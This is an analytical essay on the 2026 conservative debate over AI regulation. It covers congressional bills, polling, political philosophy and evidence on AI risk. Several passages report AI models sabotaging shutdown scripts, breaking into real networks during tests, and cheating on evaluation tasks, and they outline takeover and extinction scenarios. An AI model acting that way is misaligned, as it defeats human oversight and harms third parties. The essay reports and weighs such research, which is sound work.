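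By early December the force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported the deadline in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*, and suggested that a bill requiring government approval before a model's release would in effect write the administration's existing approach into law.

This departs from the carry-on position, although Trump still rejects a slowdown. Outside auditors are similar to Amodei's first request. The main disagreement is now whether Congress should require such checks or the president should arrange them with the companies.

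Conservatives who distrust the state have some reason to prefer a law to an informal arrangement. With a law, every company knows in advance what it has to do and can go to court if it thinks officials have misapplied the rules. Officials in an informal arrangement can be easier on one company than another, and a company that needs the government's goodwill may not dare to complain. The administration's earlier conflict with Anthropic over military uses of Claude makes this a realistic worry.

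### Republicans in Congress

Several Republican senators wanted legislation that September. Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A year earlier they had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal testing program. John Kennedy of Louisiana prepared a bill for an AI "kill switch." But senators expected none of these bills to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

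The House had similar trouble. Its committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. Saxena (2026) noted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the floor by mid-September.

By December Congress had three more ambitious proposals in front of it. Under each of them, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues considered a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. They differ in how much they would demand:

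- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, relies on independent organizations to check the models. It sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, also uses independent checkers, but it would create a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone uses them, including the company's own staff. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

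The third proposal goes beyond Amodei's request for evaluators with office access and would give the government a legal tool for the "speed limit" he had in mind. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, helped lead the original FRONTIER Act but has not signed on to the revised one, although Trahan says the two are still talking. Another Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, has argued in *Transformer* that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast.

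One sponsor is very little support. Democrats are due to take over Congress in January, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president can veto whatever passes, so a frontier AI law will need a good many Republicans unless Trump decides he wants one. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could start issuing emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, longer than the six to twelve months Amodei warned about in September.

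Social conservatives have applied some organized pressure for regulation. The Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life, joined consumer groups and AI safety organizations in a letter to Senate leaders, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published on September 16 (ARI, 2026). The signers wanted binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They also wanted Congress to consider further protections for children who use chatbots, so a family group could have reason to sign without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

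### The dissent at *The American Conservative*

Two days after Lowry's column, Luke Nicastro (2026) argued the other side in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, published in *The American Conservative*, a magazine known for opposing foreign wars and high immigration. He took the warnings seriously largely because of who was giving them. He cited Coxon and Hubinger, as well as nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies who had supported a slowdown. Nicastro hoped for a sober response from both parties, and noted that Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, had appeared alongside Bernie Sanders at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington.

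Nicastro blamed the White House for spoiling the moment. Trump called AI risk a "HOAX," and the Pentagon advertised itself as an "AI-FIRST WAR DEPARTMENT." Nicastro thought Trump's supporters had settled on beating China as their main reason for carrying on. He thought they were also trying out a villain in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many followers in AI safety. His complaint has some force, since a warning can be true even if people in an unpopular movement believe it. But the number of insiders who share a fear doesn't make it true, and they worry most about the work they do for a living.

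In *The Left Is Right About AI*, Andrew Day (2026), another of the magazine's senior editors, admitted that he agreed with Ezra Klein, a liberal *New York Times* columnist he normally attacks. Day was responding to what he saw as a growing consensus on the right that fear of AI is "dumb if not dastardly." He argued that AI agents had already gone off-script and threatened digital systems in the Hugging Face incident, and that so much of the physical world now depends on software that any threat to software deserves attention. This answers Lowry more directly than Nicastro's argument does, because it does not depend on a forecast like Hubinger's 10%.

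The dissent is disputed even within its own magazine. Day wrote that executive director Curt Mills and some regular contributors disagreed with him, although the staff usually agrees on immigration and war.

Populist politicians don't agree on a remedy either. Bannon has endorsed plans to partially nationalize the AI companies, according to an essay in Compact, a political magazine that publishes critics of free-market orthodoxy. Blackburn has sketched rules to protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities." Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has warned about people losing control of their destiny. These positions share little beyond a common enemy, and few conservatives who dislike regulation would want the government to own the companies instead.

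### Burke, Oakeshott and two kinds of caution

American conservatives have long distrusted both powerful government and sweeping change. For most of the twentieth century the two attitudes went together, because the people proposing to transform society usually wanted the state to do it. With AI they conflict, since private companies are now promising the transformation and the obvious way to slow them down is to use the state.

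Edmund Burke, the Anglo-Irish politician who wrote against the French Revolution in 1790, is the usual authority on sweeping change. He held that customs and institutions contain the experience of many generations, which no planner could reconstruct from first principles, so a wise reformer makes small repairs and watches the results. Defenders of the carry-on position can apply this warning to regulators, who would be redesigning an industry they barely understand, while critics can apply it to AI companies, which propose to redesign nearly every other part of society.

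Compact's essay develops the second reading. It compares a society to a house, whose owners can add a wing or replace the roof over the decades and still feel at home, but not if it burned down overnight and somebody put up a different building. Parents already don't know which skills will be useful to their children, and the essay connects this with Burke's fear that if the generations lost touch with each other, people would become "little better than the flies of summer." Its argument does not depend on a rogue AI, because a system that did exactly what its owners wanted could still make most people's work worthless.

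The essay also argues that distrust of the state undermines the carry-on position. Many conservatives want to let AI develop and regulate it later if it proves harmful, but those who believe regulators are usually slow, biased or incompetent should not rely on them to step in at the critical moment. *Compact* calls this plan "technocratic hubris" and prefers outright limits. It would end the pursuit of superintelligence and restrict the spread of AI that imitates human personality and competes with human writers and artists. It cites human cloning, which laws and social conventions severely limit, as a precedent.

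That is a good objection to promising guardrails later while doubting that they ever work, but a weaker argument for a ban, because officials would have to enforce the ban too. A flat prohibition leaves them less discretion than a licensing system. But cloning a person takes specialists and a laboratory, whereas *City Journal* pointed out that some AI models already ran on an ordinary laptop in 2023. Limiting the largest training projects, which need enormous data centers, would be much easier than stopping people from using software they have already downloaded.

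The critics can find some support in *National Review*'s own history. *Conservatives Must Resist AI Accelerationism*, in RealClearBooks, recalls the slogan "Don't immanentize the eschaton!", which the magazine sold on buttons during the Cold War. The phrase comes from the philosopher Eric Voegelin. The eschaton is the final, perfected state of the world in Christian belief, and to immanentize it is to try to bring it about within history by human effort. Voegelin had communism in mind, among other things. A company that promises to end disease and the need for work makes a fairly similar promise.

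But the critics' opponents can draw on the tradition too. Burke also wrote that a state "without the means of some change" cannot preserve itself. Both sides can quote the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who described the conservative in his 1956 essay "On Being Conservative" as someone who prefers "the tried to the untried." He thought that every innovation brings a certain loss and only a possible gain, so the innovator has to show that the change will be worth it. He also preferred slow change to rapid change. Either Amodei or his critics on the right could have made this argument.

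Later in the same essay, however, Oakeshott argued that government should act like an umpire, enforcing the rules of the game without telling the players how to play. He saw nothing inconsistent in being conservative about government and radical about almost everything else. Jensen Huang could endorse that view and still stand by everything he told the press in September. *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (Hammer, 2026) similarly appeals to prudence against fear, so there are advocates on both sides for prudence, the virtue Burke is most famous for recommending.

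Burke and Oakeshott cannot settle the dispute because the two camps disagree about what AI is. If AI resembles the power loom, people can adapt to it as they did before, and a law to slow it down is the reckless experiment. But if AI is about to end the market for human labor or escape human control, the companies are the ones running the experiment. In that case, a conservative could accept a stronger government for a while as the smaller change, because Burke's method of gradual repair works only if the institutions survive.

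### What voters think

Conservative voters are more worried about AI than Trump's remarks might suggest, but unlike liberals, they have not become more worried. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers about whether people are concerned that AI will end humanity.

| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
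| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Three years ago, conservatives were slightly more anxious than liberals. The gap opened because liberals became more anxious, so there is no sign here that Republican leaders have talked their voters out of a fear, though they may have kept it from spreading. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a separate survey of September 18–21, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious."

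The most quoted poll of that month came from the firm Public First, which surveyed Americans online for *Politico* on September 13–15, right after Amodei's essay. Common Dreams reported it under the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report from the Chinese-language service of Russia's state news agency, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity and 46% thought the risk was large or moderate, which together make up the 63%. A further 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. People who chose "moderate" may be much less worried than the headline implies.

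The same poll included a question about the trade-off at the center of the dispute. To make AI safer, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries, while 37% would accept the risk to keep the American lead. More respondents favored a pause (48%) than wanted development to continue (31%). None of these positions had a majority, and respondents had just spent a week hearing about extinction.

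Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released a little later, on September 30, had similar results. It found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Eighty-six percent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development." But 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own, so on that point most Americans are closer to Lowry than to Coxon.

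In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast," and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes this concern as bipartisan. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China, the administration's main reason for refusing to slow down.

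Support for regulation was already broad before the September warnings. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents. Republican officeholders could ignore those majorities because few people were voting on the issue. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters that summer, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). By October, AI data centers had become a prominent issue in several major midterm races.

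## Could an AI system cause a catastrophe, and could people switch it off?

Lowry thought people mostly had no good reason to fear AI, because it makes silly mistakes, it has no clear way to kill everyone and people could unplug it. By December 2026 researchers had tested parts of all three claims. The best models still made mistakes, but they could break into a well-secured company network without human help. Nobody had shown that an AI system could kill everyone, or that people could reliably shut down one that had spread.

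### Why a system might resist shutdown

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the main argument for expecting resistance in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Neither assumes that AI would be conscious or would hate people. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. An AI agent works toward some goal, such as making as much money as possible for a company.
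2. An agent that is off cannot reach its goal, so staying in operation helps with almost any goal.
3. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal too.
4. A capable enough agent will work this out and act on it, unless something in its goals or training outweighs the advantage.
5. Software can act on the world through computer networks, and by paying or deceiving people.
6. A system that has copied itself onto many computers has no single plug.
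7. People use resources that the agent could use, and they may try to stop it, so a powerful agent has a reason to take control away from them.

Conclusion: an AI system much more capable than people could cause a catastrophe even if nobody gave it a harmful goal.

Bostrom calls the claims about survival and resources instrumental convergence. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to get rich have different goals, but both are more likely to succeed if they stay alive and have money.

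The weak point is the step from "this would help" to "the agent will do it." Robbing a bank would help with many people's goals, but hardly any of them do it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that an agent can have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose it is considering an action equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to its user. Going ahead is worth 0 on average, the same as doing nothing. If the agent lets the user decide, and the user stops the action whenever it is harmful, the result is +10 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 5. The agent does better by leaving the switch alone because the user knows whether the action is harmful and the agent does not.

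That reason disappears if the agent is certain the action is worth +10. If it also expects the user to stop the action by mistake, it has a reason to disable the switch. So power-seeking is not inevitable, but avoiding it requires agents that stay uncertain about the value of their actions and trust human judgment. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this in a modern model, whose behavior comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote.

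### Does intelligence bring a will to dominate?

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks this picture confuses intelligence with ambition. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that intelligence helps achieve goals but does not supply them. Humans often want to dominate each other because they evolved through natural selection, which is competitive, but engineers need not build that desire into a machine. He also argued that a system clever enough to outwit everyone would be clever enough to understand what its users meant.

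Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, challenged Pinker this autumn to a public debate with money at stake. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, without giving a date. Pinker, who considered the debate a poor way to find the truth, declined and replied in writing. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins with the ending of "AI 2027," a scenario Alexander helped write. In it, a superintelligence waits until people believe it is safe, cures most diseases and ends poverty. It then covers the prairies and icecaps with factories, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because humans have become "too much of an impediment."

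Pinker finds this preposterous, but his point about ambition does not refute it, because the system in the scenario kills people who are in its way, much as a builder might kill frogs by filling in a pond without disliking them. Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate, but he draws the opposite lesson, that intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

Pinker's case is stronger on whether real systems resemble the single-minded agents of the thought experiments. Today's models learn from human writing and then from human ratings of their answers, and they usually stop when they have done what the user asked. Evan Hubinger, whose 10% estimate Lowry was answering, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) and said that his worry was about the future. Pinker and Hubinger therefore disagree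 mainly about whether models will keep behaving well as they become more capable and companies train them in new ways, and Pinker's account of where human ambition comes from cannot settle that question.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, goes further than Pinker. He argued in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that computers have no goals apart from their instructions, so a superintelligent one would wait for input. He used the Hugging Face break-in as an example. By his account, OpenAI had turned off the model's safeguards and told it to pursue advanced attacks as part of a test. The model reasoned that material held by Hugging Face would help it cheat, so it broke in. It then finished its assignment and reported the results, without trying to stay free.

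This is a tamer story than Amodei's, in which the attacks had nothing to do with the agents' task, and it is a useful correction to talk of a machine waking up. But the model broke into another company's computers because that helped with its task, which fits Omohundro's argument rather well. Kaplan would call that a bug, a failure to carry out what people intended. The people giving the warnings are afraid of more or less this kind of bug, in a system with the skills of a professional hacker. Kaplan also does not draw Lowry's conclusion, since he wants government standards and independent experts to test and approve the more powerful systems.

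### How models have behaved in tests

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested whether models would resist being shut down. They gave models a series of easy math problems and warned them partway through that a script would shut down the computer. Several models sometimes sabotaged the script and carried on with the problems, even when they were instructed not to interfere. In the most extreme case, this happened in 97% of runs.

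Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that the models were confused rather than determined to survive. The instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown were incompatible, and it was not clear which came first. When the researchers told the Gemini model they were studying that allowing the shutdown came first, it stopped interfering. This is good evidence against a survival instinct in that model, but it is less reassuring about agents in ordinary use, because people often give muddled instructions. The models in both studies are also well over a year old, which is a long time in this field.

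Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more recent cases, in which Claude models got into other organizations' real systems during tests. An outside company had built the tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This counts against the idea that such behavior is common, although Claude did the closer review of the 9.2 million transcripts that looked suspicious.

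A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, is harder to explain as a simple mix-up. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left its internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

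Models also cheat on tests. METR, the research group that Amodei wanted inside AI companies, studied agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the study, 16% of the agents' successes on METR's hard tasks involved cheating. Cheating on a test is much less serious than seizing power, but both involve reaching a goal by means that the people in charge would forbid. These cases are evidence that models sometimes overstep their limits to finish a job, but not that any model has a plan of its own that continues after the job is done.

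### Do mistakes make AI harmless?

Lowry complained about mistakes made by the free version of ChatGPT, but far better models make them too. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before. It also occasionally misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success.

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The tasks are mostly in software, and METR's researchers time skilled people on them or estimate how long they would take. The best horizon was roughly an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it had reached as much as 27 hours on a new and harder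 set of tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

The trend is more reliable than the number of hours. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same error applied to 27 hours, the true figure might be between 12 and 62 hours.

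A bigger limitation is that most of METR's tasks, unlike much of life, have answers that a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none good enough to use. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar," whereas every model's attempts a year earlier were "clearly below the bar," as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

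The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had published on work inside their own companies, and required an 80% success rate instead of 50%. He got a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on extrapolating METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

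The higher standard of reliability explains part of the gap between 27 hours and 16 minutes. But according to Faisal, OpenAI also reported in November that its models do worse on the real work its employees give them than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original set. Naam has a strong case that a company cannot yet leave its research to AI without supervision.

A model's unreliability is much less reassuring with cyberattacks, because an attacker can try again. If a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a given system, and each attempt is independent and goes unnoticed, then ten attempts give it an 89% chance of getting in at least once. A long secret plan is different, because one failure may expose it. An agent that got each of 50 steps right 95% of the time would complete all 50 only about 8% of the time. Silly mistakes are therefore a fairly good reason to doubt that current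 models could carry out an elaborate takeover, but not that they could do serious damage.

### What the hacking tests found

AISI measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges," which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* warns that the network was weakly defended, so the result does not show whether the model could attack a secure one. The model failed on another range, which simulated industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers rather than the machinery.

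The institute then spent five months building a secure one, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier ranges had contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, and this one had none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it the first time the institute tested them. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gave the results:

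| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this as a rapid advance since April.

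The test had several limits. The institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, so members of the public should not get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. Human defenders might have noticed an intruder at work for 15 hours. The researchers also told the models to attack, so the test measured their ability to attack, not whether they would do so unasked.

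Tests on real products suggest a similar pattern. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers challenges to find unknown flaws in actual software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any "Elite" ones.

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The rating also applies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general aim. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and AISI thought its own results supported it. The part of the argument about networks therefore no longer rests on speculation. Lowry said in September that AI-assisted breaches were easy to imagine, and by December a model could carry one out alone against a simulated company for less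 than $200.

### Where is the plug?

Lowry's point about unplugging holds best while a model runs only in its developer's data centers. But anyone who has a copy of the model's file and enough suitable computers can run it. If a developer publishes the file, as many Chinese companies do, it cannot recall the copies. If a model copied itself out of its developer's control, the size of the file would help the people looking for it. The largest models also need racks of specialized processors, which are mostly in data centers whose operators could check what their customers are running. A botnet of home computers would run such a model very poorly, because the machines could not exchange data fast enough, but a copy running elsewhere could still use the botnet for attacks. So a system that spread would be harder to unplug than Lowry suggests, though it would also be easier to find than the phrase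 "take over the internet" implies.

People are less certain to find a hostile system in time. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems, according to Kaplan. But one of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August, when it was gathering transcripts to show METR. Nothing terrible came of it, but a hostile system that went unnoticed for seven months would have had plenty of time to copy itself.

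Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers a model with severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything it does. Anthropic thought its models were very unlikely to be like this. But if one was, the company thought its precautions were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

### Why evaluators still rate the risk as low

That report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and were not confident that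 its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had itself listed among the report's limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which would make good behavior in those tests weaker evidence.

METR's review is limited because METR relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. The review is still probably the best available answer to whether people should panic about the models of summer 2026, and that answer is no. It supports carrying on only as long as the models' abilities stay limited, and those abilities are growing quickly.

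How long AI's limited ability will keep the risk down depends partly on whether AI speeds up AI research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

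Kaplan expects self-improvement to level off, as nearly every process does. His example is a web browser, which can never load a page before the user asks for it, however much a programmer improves it. He is surely right that there is a limit, but the example doesn't show where it is. If the limit is far above human ability, the leveling off will come too late to matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

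### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most careful case for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can control and that it will change society over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean trivial.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate what a model can do from how soon people will rely on it. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. A hospital that adopts AI likewise has to deal with liability, staff training and the risk of fatal errors, and better test scores do not remove any of those obstacles. They also doubt that superior intelligence automatically brings power, because power depends on access to money, machinery and authority. An AI system would have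 to prove itself in minor work before anyone trusted it with major decisions, and a dangerous one would usually fail before reaching that point. People could also use ordinary controls, such as audits, monitoring and circuit breakers, and give each system only the access it needs.

Much of this has held up. They predicted that practical usefulness would lag behind test scores, and both Naam's figures and the failure of every AI-designed evaluation fit that prediction. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

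Two of their premises look weaker than they did in 2025. Hospitals may adopt AI slowly, but AI companies do not have the same reasons to wait, and METR's estimate suggests that they are already getting large gains from their own models. Theirs is the one industry where rapid adoption could make everything else happen sooner. Attackers also face few of the usual obstacles. A criminal gang does not need regulatory approval or a retrained workforce, and it can tolerate a tool that fails most of the time.

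Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to earn trust gradually, which also assumes that people decide what a system can reach. In four incidents, Claude got onto the open internet because somebody had set up a test wrongly. A defender of their view could reply that these were ordinary engineering failures with ordinary remedies, such as AISI's decision to stop giving models internet access as standard. This is a good reply as long as the failures remain small enough to learn from. But somebody has to apply the remedies, so the "normal technology" view supports competent oversight much more than it supports leaving AI companies alone.

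### From a break-in to extinction

Getting into a company's network is still very far from killing everyone. Power stations and chip factories depend on people to run and repair them, so a system that wiped out humanity in 2026 would soon stop running. That is presumably why the factories come before the killing in "AI 2027." An agent that needed to stay in operation would have a strong reason to keep people alive until robots could replace them. Skeptics could make more of this than they do, since it suggests that deliberate extinction would have to wait for an enormous amount of construction, which people would probably notice. But this dependence offers no protection from a system that miscalculates, or from a person who wants everyone dead and does not care what happens to the machine.

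There is much less evidence for the steps that would follow a cyberattack. Researchers have watched models break into networks and overstep their instructions to finish a task, and have seen some interfere with a shutdown under artificial conditions. The next steps would be to hide from alert defenders for months, gather money and helpers, and keep pursuing one aim throughout. The case for expecting these steps is an argument, supported by the trend in abilities. That argument deserves some weight, because only the disaster itself could prove it conclusively, but it doesn't justify a precise probability such as 10%, or Jensen Huang's zero.

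A virus is the usual candidate for the last step, and Kaplan accepts that AI could help design a deadly one. An AI system could plausibly get people to make and release it, but researchers cannot test that step as safely as they can test a cyberattack. Killing everyone is harder still, and "AI 2027" adds drones to go after the people in bunkers. A disease that killed one person in ten would not require pursuing survivors. Humanity would survive, but about 800 million people would die.

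## Do past false alarms show that this one is false?

Nobody can yet observe most of the steps between a computer break-in and human extinction, so many people who responded to the September warnings looked at how earlier predictions of doom had turned out. They argued that people have often predicted the end of the world and the world is still here, so the latest prediction is probably wrong too.

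The columnist Cal Thomas (2026), in *Will AI cause Doomsday?*, lists several past false alarms. In 1806 crowds went to see a hen in Leeds, England, whose eggs bore the words "Christ is coming." Her owner had been writing on the eggs and putting them back inside her. In 1910 people feared that Halley's Comet would hit the earth or poison it, and the radio preacher Harold Camping later announced the end of the world as many as 12 times. Marc Hyden's R Street Institute column, *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, starts with the supposed Maya prophecy for December 2012 and the climate activist Greta Thunberg, who "seemed to forecast an apocalypse by 2023." David Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, adds the Y2K computer bug.

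James Lewis chose examples closer to AI in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In 1964 *The New Republic* announced an age of famine, and Lewis points out that an age of obesity followed. Writers in the early 1970s thought the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, but it now has about 8 billion.

Ben Landau-Taylor tried to explain the failures as well as list them, in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. He dates popular fear of a technological apocalypse to the years after the First World War, when the British statesman Stanley Baldwin warned that air power would wipe out European civilization. Later fears included radioactive fallout, overpopulation, pollution and nuclear winter. By his account, they all followed roughly the same course:

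1. Thinkers describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough. Their reasoning is usually sound.
2. Some of them sketch how it could happen within a decade or two. This takes much weaker assumptions, though the careful ones admit it.
3. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story without the caveats.
4. After 20 or 30 years people get tired of waiting and lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument.

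Landau-Taylor thinks the mistake is the leap from "possible" to "soon," which is useful to look for in any warning about AI. But METR's measurements of how fast models are improving give "soon" some support that doesn't come from a vivid story, even if they don't show that extinction is near. Landau-Taylor also grants that the failure of the vivid stories may have little bearing on the abstract case, and wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits.

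### How a technopanic spreads

In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), Adam Thierer defined a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology, especially one that young people use. He built on research into moral panics, in which people come to see a group or habit as a threat to society.

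Technopanics depend on "threat inflation," which means making a danger look bigger or more urgent than a disinterested analysis would justify. The fear then reinforces itself. Researchers find it easier to get a grant for studying a problem than for showing that there isn't one. Journalists report the most alarming results because those attract readers, politicians promise to act, and the public hears the claim so often that people accept it as common knowledge. This can happen without anyone planning it or being dishonest. Thierer suggests that the panic passes when people get used to the technology or start worrying about something newer.

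His examples include comic books, video games and social networks. In 2006 a bill to ban access to social networking sites in schools and libraries passed the House with 410 votes but died in the Senate.

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, applied the theory to AI and listed telltale signs, including quasi-religious language, constant references to films like *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls, and silence about the downsides. Some of their quotations fit well, such as the 2023 statement by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. James Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, used the same label for calls to ban superintelligence permanently. Amodei's essay fits the description much less well,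 since he asked for fairly limited measures and admitted that some would be hard to achieve.

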